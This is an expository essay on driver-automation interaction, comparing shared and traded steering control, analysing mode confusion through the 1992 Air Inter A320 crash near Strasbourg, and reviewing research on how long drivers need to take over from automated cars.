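| 99% | Needless swerve | 10 | 55 | 228 |
| 90% | Needless swerve | 100 | 130 | 241 |
| 75% | Needless swerve | 250 | 254 | 264 |
| 60% | Needless swerve | 400 | 378 | 286 |
| 99% | Does nothing | 8 | 51 | 227 |
| 90% | Does nothing | 75 | 92 | 229 |
| 75% | Does nothing | 188 | 160 | 232 |
| 60% | Does nothing | 300 | 228 | 236 |

De Winter also wrote that automation would cause fewer crashes than shared control even if it were only 75 per cent reliable and crashed the car the rest of the time. This is true, but the difference is 4 crashes in 1,000 for the stiff wheel and 14 for the soft one, and the order reverses at about 73 per cent reliability. If the automation fails by doing nothing, the stiff shared wheel leads to fewer crashes than the disconnected one at any reliability below about 84 per cent.

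Still, nobody should sell a car that gets one emergency in six wrong. At any reliability a manufacturer would accept, the calculation favours giving the automation full control for that second or so. Bhardwaj and colleagues explain that startled drivers tend to resist the automation's steering, which is harmful when that steering is correct.

The exact numbers are less reliable than the general pattern. Each fault rate comes from eight people, and three collisions out of eight are compatible with a true rate of about 9 to 76 per cent. The perfect score for the disconnected wheel was built into the experiment, because the researchers programmed the automation to avoid every obstacle and the drivers could not interfere.

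The needless swerves happened when the road was clear, so they don't belong in a count of emergencies. A car could make one in any minute of ordinary driving, and there are far more of those minutes than there are pedestrians stepping out. On these figures, the disconnected wheel remains safer until there are about 36 needless swerves for every 100 real emergencies. If real emergencies are rare enough, a system could reach that ratio even while being right almost all the time.

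The soft shared wheel seems to have done badly because its automation was too gentle to make much difference within one second. Its drivers hit 23 per cent of the obstacles when the automation helped them and 25 per cent when it did nothing, though the second figure is rough because it comes from so few cases. This result is weak evidence of how well a gentle pull works over several minutes, which is what most haptic shared control is for.

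Abbink wanted to leave emergency systems out of the debate. Automatic braking, for example, acts in roughly the last 0.8 seconds before a crash, when it is too late for a human to do anything useful, and no driver relies on it to follow the car in front. De Winter accused him of removing a counterexample by redefining the question. Abbink has the better argument on braking, since his definition of sharing covers only tasks that either party could do alone. The swerve is less clear, because half of the 24 drivers whose automation did nothing avoided the obstacle on their own.

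Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest a steering wheel that stiffens when the automation's confidence is high and softens when it is low. This would help if that confidence is well founded, but it would make things worse if the system detects a nonexistent obstacle with complete confidence.

### With four seconds instead of one

Sharing control worked better than taking turns when drivers had more time. In *Who's the Boss?*, Bhardwaj and colleagues had 11 people steer a simulated vehicle around obstacles at 36 km/h, with each obstacle appearing about four seconds ahead. Of the ten obstacles on each run, two were invisible to the driver and another two to the automation. The drivers knew this would happen, but not where.

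One experiment compared three ways for a driver to work with automation. In the first, the driver took over by pressing a button. In the second, the automation took over when it expected a collision. In the third, called haptic sharing, both steered through a motorised wheel. Button takeover performed worst when the automation missed an obstacle, and automatic takeover performed worst when the driver couldn't see one. Haptic sharing performed best overall. But combining human and automation had a drawback, because the pair occasionally hit obstacles that both could see.

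This result is fairly easy to reconcile with the emergency study, which it seems to contradict. Automation that misses two obstacles in ten is 80 per cent reliable. At that level, the calculation above also puts the stiff shared wheel slightly ahead of the disconnected one when the automation fails by doing nothing. Four seconds is also long enough for someone to feel the wheel move, look for the reason and decide whether to go along with it.

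### A truce based on complexity

Petermeijer thinks that Abbink and De Winter disagree mainly because De Winter imagines roads where the automation works well and Abbink imagines roads where it doesn't. Petermeijer therefore proposes that the best design depends on the complexity of the environment. Traded control would be best on simple roads such as motorways, and shared control in moderately complex surroundings. In the most complex surroundings, such as a city centre with mixed traffic, manual driving would have to replace even shared control.

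The reasoning depends on how much warning drivers get. On a simple road, the automation can detect problems early and hand over control in good time, so drivers rarely have to rush. In a town, the amount of warning is unpredictable, and a driver who is already steering can act at once. Petermeijer expects traded control to be used on more kinds of road as automation improves.

He presents this as a hypothesis and illustrates it with curves that don't come from data. It is a sensible guess, but it depends on what "complexity" means. If a complex road is just one where the automation often fails, the hypothesis is close to being true by definition. A test would have to measure complexity separately, for instance by counting junctions and pedestrians, and then run both designs with the same algorithm on a range of roads. A complicated street can also call for a simple decision, as in emergency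 braking. If a collision is half a second away, the car should brake, however many cyclists and delivery vans are around.

A car could combine the two approaches by sharing the steering in normal driving and taking over completely for an emergency swerve. Shared control could also be used in the transition between automated and manual driving. In *Transitions of control authority between highly automated driving and manual control*, van Dintel, Petermeijer and colleagues (2019) set out to replace the usual abrupt handover, in which the driver suddenly has the whole job, with a gradual one.

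### Newer comparisons

De Winter and colleagues complained that very few experiments had directly compared sharing control with trading it. Researchers have since run more, including a simulator test that *Can Shared Control Improve Overtaking Performance?* (2022) reports, in which 13 drivers overtook in traffic with either a shared-control system or conventional Level 2 functions. Shared control did better on safety and acceptance, and the transfers of control were longer and smoother.

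In 2026, George and colleagues, who include Abbink, published a more demanding comparison. Their 24 drivers wore virtual-reality headsets and travelled at a fixed 50 km/h along a rural road, overtaking slower vehicles with oncoming traffic. In every automated run, the car at some point steered towards a motorcyclist as if it had failed to detect them, and this time it gave the driver no warning.

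With shared control, drivers reacted sooner, kept a longer minimum time to collision with the motorcyclist, and needed less peak force. The researchers had also predicted less fighting over the wheel but found no evidence of it. In ratings after each run, drivers tended to feel more in control and understand the car better with shared steering. They felt about equally responsible under both designs.

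This supports Abbink's side, with reservations. The difference in reaction time was very large, but the researchers measured it differently in the two designs. Under traded control, they counted a reaction when the driver pushed hard enough to switch the automation off, while under shared control they counted one when driver and automation began pushing against each other. Nishimura and colleagues found that a relaxed arm can register as resistance when the motor moves the wheel, so some of the quick reactions under shared control may have been just the resistance of arms that hadn't moved yet. The longer time to collision is harder to dismiss, though that difference was smaller.

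George and colleagues call their results preliminary. They chose simple versions of both designs to bring out the contrast, and the traded version had no warnings or takeover requests, which a real system might have. The drivers also expected trouble, because the researchers had told them that the automation might cause collisions, and it tried to cause one in all eight automated runs. Each person spent only about 14 minutes on the test drives, while Mackworth's observers took around half an hour to lose their vigilance.

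## Mode confusion, or not knowing who is in control

The drivers' ratings in the experiment by George and colleagues suggest that feeling in control and feeling responsible are separate judgements. A person can get either wrong. They can misjudge what the machine is doing, or know what it is doing but misjudge what they still have to do. People use the term "mode confusion" for both mistakes.

### What a mode is

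A mode is a state of a machine that determines what its controls do. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) gives the example of a universal remote. Someone presses the power button to start the DVD player but switches off the television instead, because the remote is in TV mode.

The term "mode error" comes from early text editors, which had one mode for typing text and another for giving commands. In one experimental editor, typing the word "edit" while in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript and the means of recovering it. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, examined about 1,000 slips of all kinds and defined a mode error as an "erroneous classification of the situation". The person has a sensible intention and carries it out correctly, but has mistaken the situation. Norman named aircraft autopilots and digital watches as devices whose buttons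 and displays change meaning with the mode.

According to *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, a mode error requires both a user who has lost track of the setting and a machine that treats the same input differently depending on that setting. Retraining the user therefore addresses only one of the two causes.

To avoid such errors, people need mode awareness, a term used by Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied pilots in computerised cockpits. *Multimodal Feedback for Passengers of Automated Driving Vehicles* (Wald, 2024) summarises their definition as knowing what each mode does, when to use it, how to switch to another, and which one is active. Mode awareness is situation awareness applied to the machine, so it includes anticipating what the machine will do next. With automation, people can also make a mode error by doing nothing. For example,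 a driver may fail to brake for a queue ahead because they wrongly believe the car will do it.

Mode confusion is the mistaken belief behind a mode error, which is something a person does or fails to do. Researchers define mode confusion somewhat differently. Wald uses the term when a system behaves differently from what its user expected because the user knew too little or observed wrongly. Tinga, van Zeumeren and colleagues (2023), in *Development and evaluation of a human machine interface to support mode awareness*, use it for confusion about which mode is active and what that mode can do. Confusion in Wald's sense comes with a surprise, but in the second sense a driver can be confused for an hour on an empty motorway without anything surprising happening. The second definition is more useful for cars because it covers the most worrying drivers, those who are confused but haven't been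 surprised yet.

Tinga and colleagues also include the driver's responsibilities in mode awareness, which affects the choice of remedy. If a driver thinks the lane centring is on when it is off, a clearer symbol may be enough. But it is unlikely to help a driver who knows the car is steering and concludes that it is fine to read. Differences between the cars on sale make this second mistake easy. A Mercedes customer who trades in an S-Class that has Drive Pilot for the 2026 model gets a car that handles more kinds of driving, but loses permission to watch a film in a traffic jam.

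### Minus thirty-three

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter was approaching Strasbourg in cloud with 96 people on board. The crew had planned a different approach and changed it late to avoid a delay. A controller then guided them by radar to a position from which they couldn't line up in time. They had to correct their direction, prepare the aircraft for landing and start the descent at the same time, while the autopilot flew the aircraft.

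An A320 pilot could specify a descent to the autopilot as either an angle in degrees or a vertical speed in feet per minute. The same knob set either value, and the same window displayed it. According to *Airbus A320-111*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration, the window showed a 3.3-degree descent as "-3.3" and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33", with the active mode marked nearby. The captain had briefed the approach as 3.3 degrees.

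For an angle, the rate of descent depends on how fast the aircraft is moving over the ground:

rate of descent = ground speed × tan(angle)

The investigators put the correct rate at about 800 feet per minute. For a 3.3-degree descent, this corresponds to a ground speed of about 13,900 feet per minute (800 / tan 3.3°), or 137 knots. In vertical-speed mode, the number in the window is in hundreds of feet per minute regardless of ground speed, so 33 means 3,300, about four times the correct rate. At 137 knots, that would be a descent angle of more than 13 degrees.

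The aircraft descended 2,380 feet, from 5,000 feet to 2,620, where it hit a mountain. At 3,300 feet per minute, the descent would take 43 seconds, which fits the FAA's figure of about 45. At 800 feet per minute, it would have taken three minutes, and after 45 seconds the aircraft would still have been at 4,400 feet, well above the mountain. Eighty-seven people died and nine survived.

The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) concludes that the autopilot was "almost certainly" in vertical-speed mode, but rates two explanations only as "quite probable". The first is that the crew believed the angle mode was on, perhaps because they had forgotten to change modes or had pressed the wrong button, one further along the panel that switched the altitude display between feet and metres. The second is that the captain knew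 the vertical-speed mode was on but dialled in "33" from memory because that was the number in the briefing.

The investigators couldn't rule out a fault in the panel either, though they thought it unlikely. Eight months later, a panel of the same type did pass wrong values to an autopilot, but this was the only known case in more than a million hours of A320 flying. The Commission of Investigation's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993) therefore says that nobody could establish the reason for the steep descent "with any degree of certainty". The FAA's later account is firmer, calling the mistaken selection "highly probable".

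Only the first explanation is a mode error in Norman's sense. In the second, the captain classified the situation correctly but entered a number without thinking about its unit. The display window made both mistakes easy. After the accident, it was changed to show vertical speeds with two more zeros, as in "-3300", which helps prevent both.

The crew could have noticed the steep descent from its rate, the abnormally low nose or the rising speed. The captain had caught one seven weeks earlier, when he saw another A320 reach a descent rate of 5,000 feet per minute and overrode its autopilot. But at Strasbourg both pilots were concentrating on lining up with the runway. They hardly spoke and skipped many of the required call-outs. The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system. About 30 seconds into the descent, the captain remarked that they needed to watch it.

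Crews seem to have made similar mistakes fairly regularly. The Commission of Investigation estimated from reported incidents that such errors went unnoticed for some time about once in 100,000 flying hours. At that rate, the A320 fleet would have had ten or more by the end of 1992, and the investigators warned that figures based on reports tend to be too low. Nearly all of these crews must have caught the error in time, which is reassuring about the pilots, but the window remains a concern.

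### What makes mode errors likelier

Having many modes makes confusion more likely, particularly when the modes are linked. On the A320, one button changed the horizontal and vertical references together. A pilot who used the heading mode to follow a controller's instructions also got the vertical-speed mode, and had to remember this several minutes later when it was time to descend.

Weak mode indications make the confusion worse. The Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993) criticizes new aircraft in general for indicating their modes with small letters and digits, which a pilot has to look at directly and decode. This crew had a map of their horizontal position but no equivalent picture of their descent. The investigators accepted that the crew had cross-checked poorly, but expected other crews to have similar lapses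 however well they were trained.

Some modes change by themselves, for example when an aircraft reaches a set altitude, though none seems to have done so at Strasbourg. Airbus' *Inappropriate V/S Target during Autoflight Mode Reversion* describes a crew who raised their target altitude to 5,000 feet while the aircraft was levelling off as it climbed towards 3,000 feet. Changing the target at that moment made the flight guidance fall back to the vertical-speed mode, and the aircraft began to descend instead of climbing further. It was descending at 2,600 feet per minute before the crew pulled the sidestick, and it got down to 1,400 feet above the ground.

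When this mode change happened, the crew got three clicks, a white box around the mode display and ten seconds of flashing guidance bars. These signals showed that the mode had changed, but the crew still had to work out what the new mode would do and whether they wanted it.

Mode confusion is now possible in ordinary cars too. If a car has adaptive cruise control, lane centring and automatic emergency braking, and each can be off, waiting or acting, there are 27 combinations, although no real car would allow all of them. Suppose the lane markings fade and the lane centring stops steering while the cruise control carries on. The car has dropped from Level 2 to Level 1 automation without the driver asking for it. It still keeps its speed and distance, so on a straight road hardly anything feels different, and the main clue may be a dashboard symbol changing colour.

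A little later, the car brakes on its own. This could be the cruise control routinely slowing for traffic, or the emergency system acting because the driver and the cruise control both missed something. A driver who mistakes emergency braking for cruise control will trust the cruise control in situations it can't handle. The driver's own actions can also have different effects in different cars. A tap on the brake might cancel only the cruise control in one model but also cancel the lane centring in another, so someone driving a hire car may wrongly assume the lane centring is still on.

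Research on drivers supports the worry that they confuse similar modes. Wald cites several studies in which combining partial automation (Level 2) and conditional automation (Level 3) in one car led to confusion or reduced mode awareness. The two feel almost identical from the driver's seat, but only Level 3 allows the driver to look away. The psychologists Ina Petermann and Bernhard Schlag concluded that a car should have no more than three clearly different levels. Tinga and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which the automation failed silently, and participants who missed the failure ended up on the hard shoulder.

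### Coloured light and a leaning car

Tinga and colleagues tried to fix the problem with a better display. They first redefined the modes around the driver's duties. They merged Levels 1 and 2 into one mode, because in both the technology can stop without notice and the driver has to stay involved. A second mode covers Level 3, where the driver is on standby, and a third covers Level 4, where the driver could sleep. Manual driving is the fourth. This is one more mode than Petermann and Schlag advised, but each mode requires something different of the driver, which is not true of each SAE level.

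They then ran five studies with 146 people in all (68, 24, 29, 16 and 9), using interviews, questionnaires and sessions in which people thought aloud while looking at a design. They used the results to design a display that always shows the current mode and how long it will last. It fills the car with ambient light, supported by icons, so that the driver doesn't have to look at one spot. In a final round, 18 people tried the display in virtual reality while the designers kept improving it. The participants understood it well and found it fairly undemanding.

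That is encouraging, but it mostly shows whether people can read the display. A driver can interpret a coloured glow correctly in a test but stop noticing it after a month of commuting. Tinga and colleagues call for tests in driving simulators and on the road.

They also made a debatable choice about responsibility. Their participants didn't want the car to tell them too directly what they could do, such as work on a laptop, so the display only nudges them towards suitable behaviour. Yet other studies they cite found that drivers noticed hazards better when the car told them whether they needed to monitor the road. Drivers may well dislike being told, but if their mistake is about their duty, it seems odd to make them infer that duty from the colour of the light.

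At the Technical University of Munich, Wald tested a physical signal that is closer to those a horse gives its rider. A modified car tilted its body forwards, backwards and sideways to signal what its automation was about to do. Drivers sense the tilt mainly through the inner ear, so it works without a hand on the wheel or an eye on the dashboard. In a project with Audi, Wald ran three studies on real motorways with 143 participants. The car simulated assisted, partially automated and highly automated driving, and combined the movements with sights and sounds in various ways. The first study tested each level separately, and the later ones had drivers move between levels.

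During partially automated driving, when drivers had to monitor the car, the movements made the job easier. During highly automated driving, when drivers could do something else, they found the same movements distracting. Wald therefore recommends using the movements in partial automation and keeping all feedback to a minimum in high automation.

Participants rated the movements as less meaningful after being told about them and consciously experiencing them, though they still found the car more predictable with the movements than without. People may get more from such a signal when they don't have to think about it, which is roughly how riders describe a horse. Or the explanation may have led participants to expect more from the movements than they experienced.

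This is decent support for part of the horse metaphor. On a real road, people who are supposed to be paying attention benefit from feeling what the automation is about to do. But the driver can tell from a lean to the left only that the car is about to do something, not whether anyone needs to check the mirror.

### Can a driver feel who is in control?

In the metaphor, a rider is supposed to sense the next manoeuvre and also know from the reins alone whether the horse or the rider is leading. In a car with haptic shared control, the equivalent of the reins is the force on the steering wheel, which may be too small to notice.

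The two-spring model shows when this happens. With the wheel at rest, the force the driver feels is

F = [Kh·Ka / (Kh + Ka)] · (θh − θa)

Kh and Ka are the stiffnesses of the driver and the automation, and θh and θa are their target angles. The table uses the earlier values for a tight rein (Ka = 0.5) and a loose rein (Ka = 8), and adds a driver who holds the wheel one-tenth as firmly.

| Driver's stiffness | Disagreement | Force on a tight rein | Force on a loose rein |
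|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (firm) | 10 degrees | 4 | 16 |
| 2 (firm) | 1 degree | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 (light) | 10 degrees | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 (light) | 1 degree | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Any | None | 0 | 0 |

A driver with a firm hold and a different plan from the automation can easily tell the two reins apart, because one pushes back four times as hard as the other. With a light hold, the difference shrinks to about 40 per cent. If the driver and the automation agree, there is no force, whoever is leading. A loose rein is meant for driving with a light hold and in agreement with the automation, so the force is least useful for telling who is in control during the long, uneventful stretches when a driver is most likely to forget.

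The model is a little too pessimistic. It leaves out the road, and in a bend a driver can feel how much of the steering the car is doing, even if both are steering along the same line. A driver can also feel both where the wheel goes and how hard it pushes. If someone nudges a loose-rein wheel lightly, it barely moves, so they can tell who is in control in half a second without looking at the dashboard. Riders do something similar when they take up the reins to see whether the horse is listening. This is an advantage over a dashboard symbol, but it only helps drivers who think to check.

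People also don't always notice a physical sensation that is strong enough to feel. The Strasbourg aircraft was pointing abnormally far down, and neither pilot mentioned it. The survivors remembered no sign of trouble before the crash, though their evidence is limited because most didn't remember the impact either. This may be partly because the body senses changes in motion much better than steady motion. Once a dive is steady, it feels a lot like level flight.

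A stick that moved under the captain's hand might have been a better warning, since it would have moved unusually far forward when he expected only a gentle descent. The NASA design would also have removed the ambiguous number, because its pilots point at a place instead of dialling a value. But nobody has tested whether a pilot absorbed in lining up with a runway would notice this movement.

The H-Mode designers deliberately changed the feel of the control at each handover and added lines, arrows or vibration to mark it, rather than relying on faint forces. So the objection is right that a driver also needs lights and warnings, and the designers had in effect conceded it. This weakens any claim that the reins make mode displays unnecessary. But displays may not prevent confusion either, since the A320 showed its crew the active mode right next to the number.

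### A sliding scale instead of modes

One could try to prevent mode confusion by removing the modes. In a car where the automation's stiffness varied smoothly, the driver would get more or less help, without separate tight-rein and loose-rein modes to confuse.

A pure sliding scale works better for steering than one might expect, because a push to the left always turns the wheel to the left and only the amount varies. Norman's mode errors happen because the same action does something different in another mode, as when typing a word deletes a manuscript. Suppose a driver believes the automation's stiffness is 0.5 when it is really 8, and steers for 10 degrees. The driver expects to get 8 degrees and gets 2, while feeling four times the expected resistance, so the hand starts correcting the error immediately. The Strasbourg crew felt no such resistance when they entered "33" into the autopilot,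 and they had most of a minute to discover the mistake.

But a sliding scale also removes the moment of change, when a driver is most likely to notice that control has shifted. Suppose the stiffness rises from 0.5 to 8 over several minutes as the software's confidence increases, and the driver happens to agree with its steering throughout. The driver feels no force, and discovers that the software has been steering only when the driver next wants to steer differently, which could be to avoid a cyclist. A gradual decrease is worse, because a relaxed driver on a straight road may not notice the stiffness fading to zero until the car fails to turn into a bend.

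Some changes can't be gradual. The automation either has a lane to follow or has lost it, and an intermediate stiffness in the controls can't make up for losing it. Similarly, the driver is either allowed to look away from the road or not, even if the scale of control doesn't mark where that changes.

A continuum of settings makes sense as long as the driver's duty is the same at every setting. If the driver must always watch the road, designers can let the force vary as smoothly as they like, provided that the driver can always find out the current setting and gets a clear signal when the automation disengages. A setting that lets the driver stop watching should be separate and hard to enter by accident.

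## What happens when drivers must take over

The time budget is the time between a Level 3 car's takeover request and the moment the driver must be in control. If the request comes 7 seconds before the car would hit a broken-down lorry, the time budget is 7 seconds. Researchers have mostly studied how long this budget should be by distracting people in a driving simulator and then sounding an alarm.

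### From the alarm to a steady car

Suppose the alarm sounds while the driver is playing a game on a tablet. The driver has to notice it, look up at the road, work out what is happening, and decide whether to brake, change lanes or carry on. Meanwhile, they have to get their hands and feet back to the controls. Once they have acted, they still have to steady the car.

These steps overlap, and the physical ones are quick. In simulator tests, drivers typically look at the road within about a second and touch the wheel within two. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, describe grabbing the wheel as close to automatic.

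Understanding the scene takes much longer. Lu (2020), in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, showed 34 people video clips of traffic that lasted between 1 and 20 seconds. After each clip, they placed cars on a screen where they remembered seeing them. Their count of the cars was more accurate after longer clips, but the improvement levelled off somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds.

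In a second experiment, some clips showed a car ahead slowing to a stop, and 32 people chose whether to brake, swerve left, swerve right or do nothing. Even after watching for 9 seconds, they chose correctly in only 75 per cent of the dangerous scenes. In one-second clips, the hazard in front kept them from checking the rear-view mirror.

Remembering every nearby car is more than driving requires, since a driver can brake without knowing the position of a van three lanes away. But Lu's participants were already looking at the screen and didn't have to put down a tablet first, as a distracted driver might. The exact times may differ on the road, but the delay between touching the wheel and understanding the traffic is long enough to matter.

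A hand on the wheel is therefore poor evidence that a driver is ready. The H-Mode car prototype did not hand over control if nobody was touching the stick. This check detects a driver who hasn't responded at all, but not one who has grabbed the stick without understanding what is happening.

A display can help with the slower part of taking over, which is deciding what to do. Eriksson and colleagues had 25 people play Angry Birds in a simulated car that prompted them to take over 12 seconds before it would reach a slow vehicle. The drivers had to judge whether faster traffic coming up in the left lane gave them room to pull out. All of them felt a vibration in the seat, and in some runs a display also highlighted the slow vehicle, marked the left lane as free or blocked, or showed an arrow for the right manoeuvre. None of the displays made the first reaction significantly faster, but marking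 the lane or showing the arrow led to more correct decisions. The red barrier that marked a blocked lane was based on the H-Mode displays.

Most experiments measure takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate input, often defined as turning the wheel by 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal 10 per cent of the way down. The driver must still steady the car after that, and Maggi, Romano and Carsten (2020), in *Transitions Between Highly Automated and Longitudinally Assisted Driving*, cite earlier studies in which this took up to 15 seconds. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes an earlier experiment in which some drivers pressed the brake but did nothing else to avoid a collision.

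### Five seconds or seven

In *“Take over!”* (2013), an early and influential experiment on time budgets, Gold, Damböck and colleagues put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator that drove itself at 120 km/h in the right-hand lane of a three-lane motorway. The participants did a visual search task on a tablet, having been told that the automation was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it asked for help. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved away to reveal a crash blocking the lane. The alarm sounded when half of the participants were 5 seconds from the crash and the other half were 7 seconds away. A separate group drove the same road by hand, without an alarm.

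Four people had noticed the crash too early, which left 28 for the analysis. With 5 seconds to take over, drivers first braked after 2.06 seconds on average, or first steered after 2.27. With 7 seconds, they first braked after 3.10 seconds, or first steered after 3.65. They used some of the extra time to decide and the rest to carry out the manoeuvre.

The faster reactions were generally worse. With 5 seconds, drivers braked more and checked their mirrors and blind spot less, and three stopped needlessly or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Only a minority in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The next lane was always empty in the simulator, but on a real motorway some drivers might have hit another car.

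A little arithmetic shows why a late reaction costs so much. Let v be the car's speed, T the time budget, and t the time the driver takes to start braking. The car is then v·(T − t) from the obstacle, and stopping at a steady deceleration a takes a distance of v²/(2a). Setting these equal gives the braking needed to stop just in time:

a = v / [2·(T − t)]

At 120 km/h (33.3 m/s), a driver with a 5-second budget who starts braking after 2.1 seconds needs a deceleration of 5.7 m/s², which is hard braking but possible on a dry road. A driver who takes 3.5 seconds needs 11.1 m/s², more than most cars can manage. With a 7-second budget, the same slow driver needs only 4.8 m/s². The required deceleration is inversely proportional to the time left when braking starts, so a delay of 1.4 seconds nearly doubles it when the budget is short.

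Even with 7 seconds, these drivers did worse than people who had been driving all along. Their maximum acceleration, counting both braking and swerving, averaged 5.67 m/s², compared with 1.78 for manual drivers who had the same amount of time. Only eight manual drivers were in that comparison, but the gap is wide. The 5-second and 7-second automated groups didn't differ significantly on this measure, so the experiment is better evidence that 7 seconds is still short than that it is much safer than 5.

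### When nothing is urgent

Many takeovers happen with no obstacle ahead, such as when the motorway is about to end. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton tested this situation with 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 mph. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, taking longer when they had been doing something else. Eriksson warned that giving people only 7 seconds in routine cases could make them swerve or brake harshly for no reason.

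The slowest driver took 25.7 seconds, more than thirteen times as long as the fastest, but may not have needed that long. If nothing is about to happen, it makes sense to finish a sentence, adjust the seat and check the mirrors before taking the wheel.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between what drivers can do and what they have reason to do. It combines 129 experiments involving 4,556 participants and reports 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. Those averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which a display counted down from 60 seconds, so people had little reason to hurry.

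They also compared conditions within the same experiment, which gives a better idea of what causes the differences:

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget rather than a shorter one | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a device in the hand | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a mounted screen | 0.29 seconds slower |
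| Second takeover rather than the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Sound or vibration rather than a visual signal alone | 1.41 seconds faster |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound or vibration come from five or fewer studies each. Age had no consistent effect, even though older people have slower simple reactions. Older drivers may compensate by being more cautious and less absorbed in other tasks.

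Watching a film on a mounted screen delays a driver's takeover by about a third of a second. Holding a tablet delays it by more than a second, because the driver has to deal with the tablet first. Zhang and colleagues conclude that cars shouldn't let drivers use handheld devices if an urgent takeover is possible.

Drivers were one second faster on their second takeover, which suggests that these results may underestimate takeover times in everyday driving. In most of the experiments, people were told that the car would ask them to take over, then tested repeatedly within an hour or two. Someone who gets their first request after three uneventful months of commuting could be much slower.

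### Why the average is the wrong number

If a carmaker set its time budget at the average takeover time, a large share of drivers would not have enough time to take over. The budget has to be long enough for slow drivers, some of whom take much longer than average.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, lists one experiment in which older drivers were reading when they received a non-urgent request to take over. They took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a log-normal curve, a common shape for reaction times, about 1 driver in 12 would take longer than 7 seconds and 1 in 1,000 would take longer than 14. Some of them could have responded faster if necessary, so these figures overstate the time required. But a fleet of cars will make millions of requests, so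 even a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean thousands of responses that slow.

The published average takeover times also leave out the worst cases. Zhang and colleagues point out that a driver who doesn't react before the simulated crash has no takeover time to record, so the average looks better than it should. They found that groups with a higher average also had a wider spread, so the average is some help in estimating the slowest times. They still decline to recommend a safe time budget, because the drivers who crash may be extreme cases, such as someone who has fallen asleep.

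Nearly all this evidence comes from simulators, and only 5 of the 129 studies used a real car. Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, less than half the figure from the experiments. This doesn't show that ordinary drivers are that quick on the road, because people testing a prototype are usually paid to watch it.

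Researchers who have tested fixed time budgets for takeovers recommend anything from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues attribute this range to differences in the drivers, the traffic and what counts as a good takeover. The recommendations also depend on which budgets were tested. In 8 of the 11 studies Liang and colleagues tabulate, the recommended budget was the longest one tested or an even longer one. An experiment that compares only 4 and 7 seconds can show that 4 is too short, but it can't show that 7 is enough.

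If a takeover request comes very early, a driver who sees no reason for it may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. But in one of the studies Liang and colleagues cite, older people preferred 45 seconds' notice to 15, so it isn't clear how early is too early.

Liang and colleagues propose that the car should adapt the budget to the driver:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

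The buffer allows extra time for carrying out the manoeuvre and for errors in the prediction. Across the tabulated studies, the recommended time budgets exceeded the typical takeover time of 2.65 seconds by an average of 6.0 seconds, so the buffer was more than twice as long as the takeover itself. Most of those recommendations were minimums, so the buffer is probably a minimum too.

The proposal is sensible, but it requires predicting how long a particular driver will take on a particular occasion, and the review found 23 factors that affect this. The car also has to detect the problem early enough. It can use a map to locate the end of a motorway and give as much warning as the driver needs. But if the vehicle in front swerves to reveal a crash, the car can't give 15 seconds of warning, even if it predicts that the driver will need that long.

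A car can give drivers more time by asking for their attention before asking them to take control. Lu tested this with 41 drivers in a simulator. In one condition, the car asked them to watch the road 12 seconds before a pedestrian crossing, and requested a takeover only if somebody was actually crossing. In the other, it gave only the takeover request, 5 seconds before it would hit the pedestrians. The early request got drivers to look at the road, and they then took over better and reported less workload and more trust. The request resembles a horse's hesitation, which gets its rider's attention. Early requests work for places that a map can mark as risky in advance, though a driver who gets them at every empty crossing may eventually stop looking up.

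### When the driver decides to take over

Drivers also take over by choice, perhaps because they are bored or dislike how the car is driving. It seems natural to assume that drivers who choose the moment are ready.

Maggi and colleagues tested this at the University of Leeds with 16 people aged 27 to 45. Each did twelve runs in a simulator, starting with five minutes of automated driving while they searched for arrows on a laptop. In some runs, a recorded voice then asked them to take over. In others, they had to take over without a prompt after completing 280 searches. They had no time limit either way, and adaptive cruise control kept controlling the speed afterwards.

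Drivers took 4.98 seconds on average to put their hands on the wheel and press the button when the car prompted a change in control, and 9.51 seconds when they started the change themselves. When they started it, they also held the wheel 1.25 seconds longer before pressing the button and were more engaged with the driving.

People who set their own pace took nearly twice as long, presumably because they used the time to prepare. This suggests that a request hurries people even when nothing is urgent and the researchers have told them so. However, the difference is only just statistically significant, and timing started at the voice message in one case and at the end of the arrow task in the other. The drivers' decision also wasn't very spontaneous, since the researchers had told them when to make it.

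The researchers also varied how the car returned steering control to the driver. In some runs, the driver got full control at once. In others, the car kept up strong lane guidance or a weaker form of assistance for 2 to 15 seconds. Drivers who had started the handover themselves fought strong guidance harder, and reducing their authority worsened both their performance and their comfort. When the car had started the handover, letting the car keep more authority during the transition worked better.

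Gradual handover is one of the main uses people have suggested for haptic shared control, but this result shows that its value depends on what the driver is trying to do. Someone who looks up from a laptop after a voice alert may welcome a wheel that keeps the car in its lane, but the same wheel will hinder a driver who takes over to change lanes.

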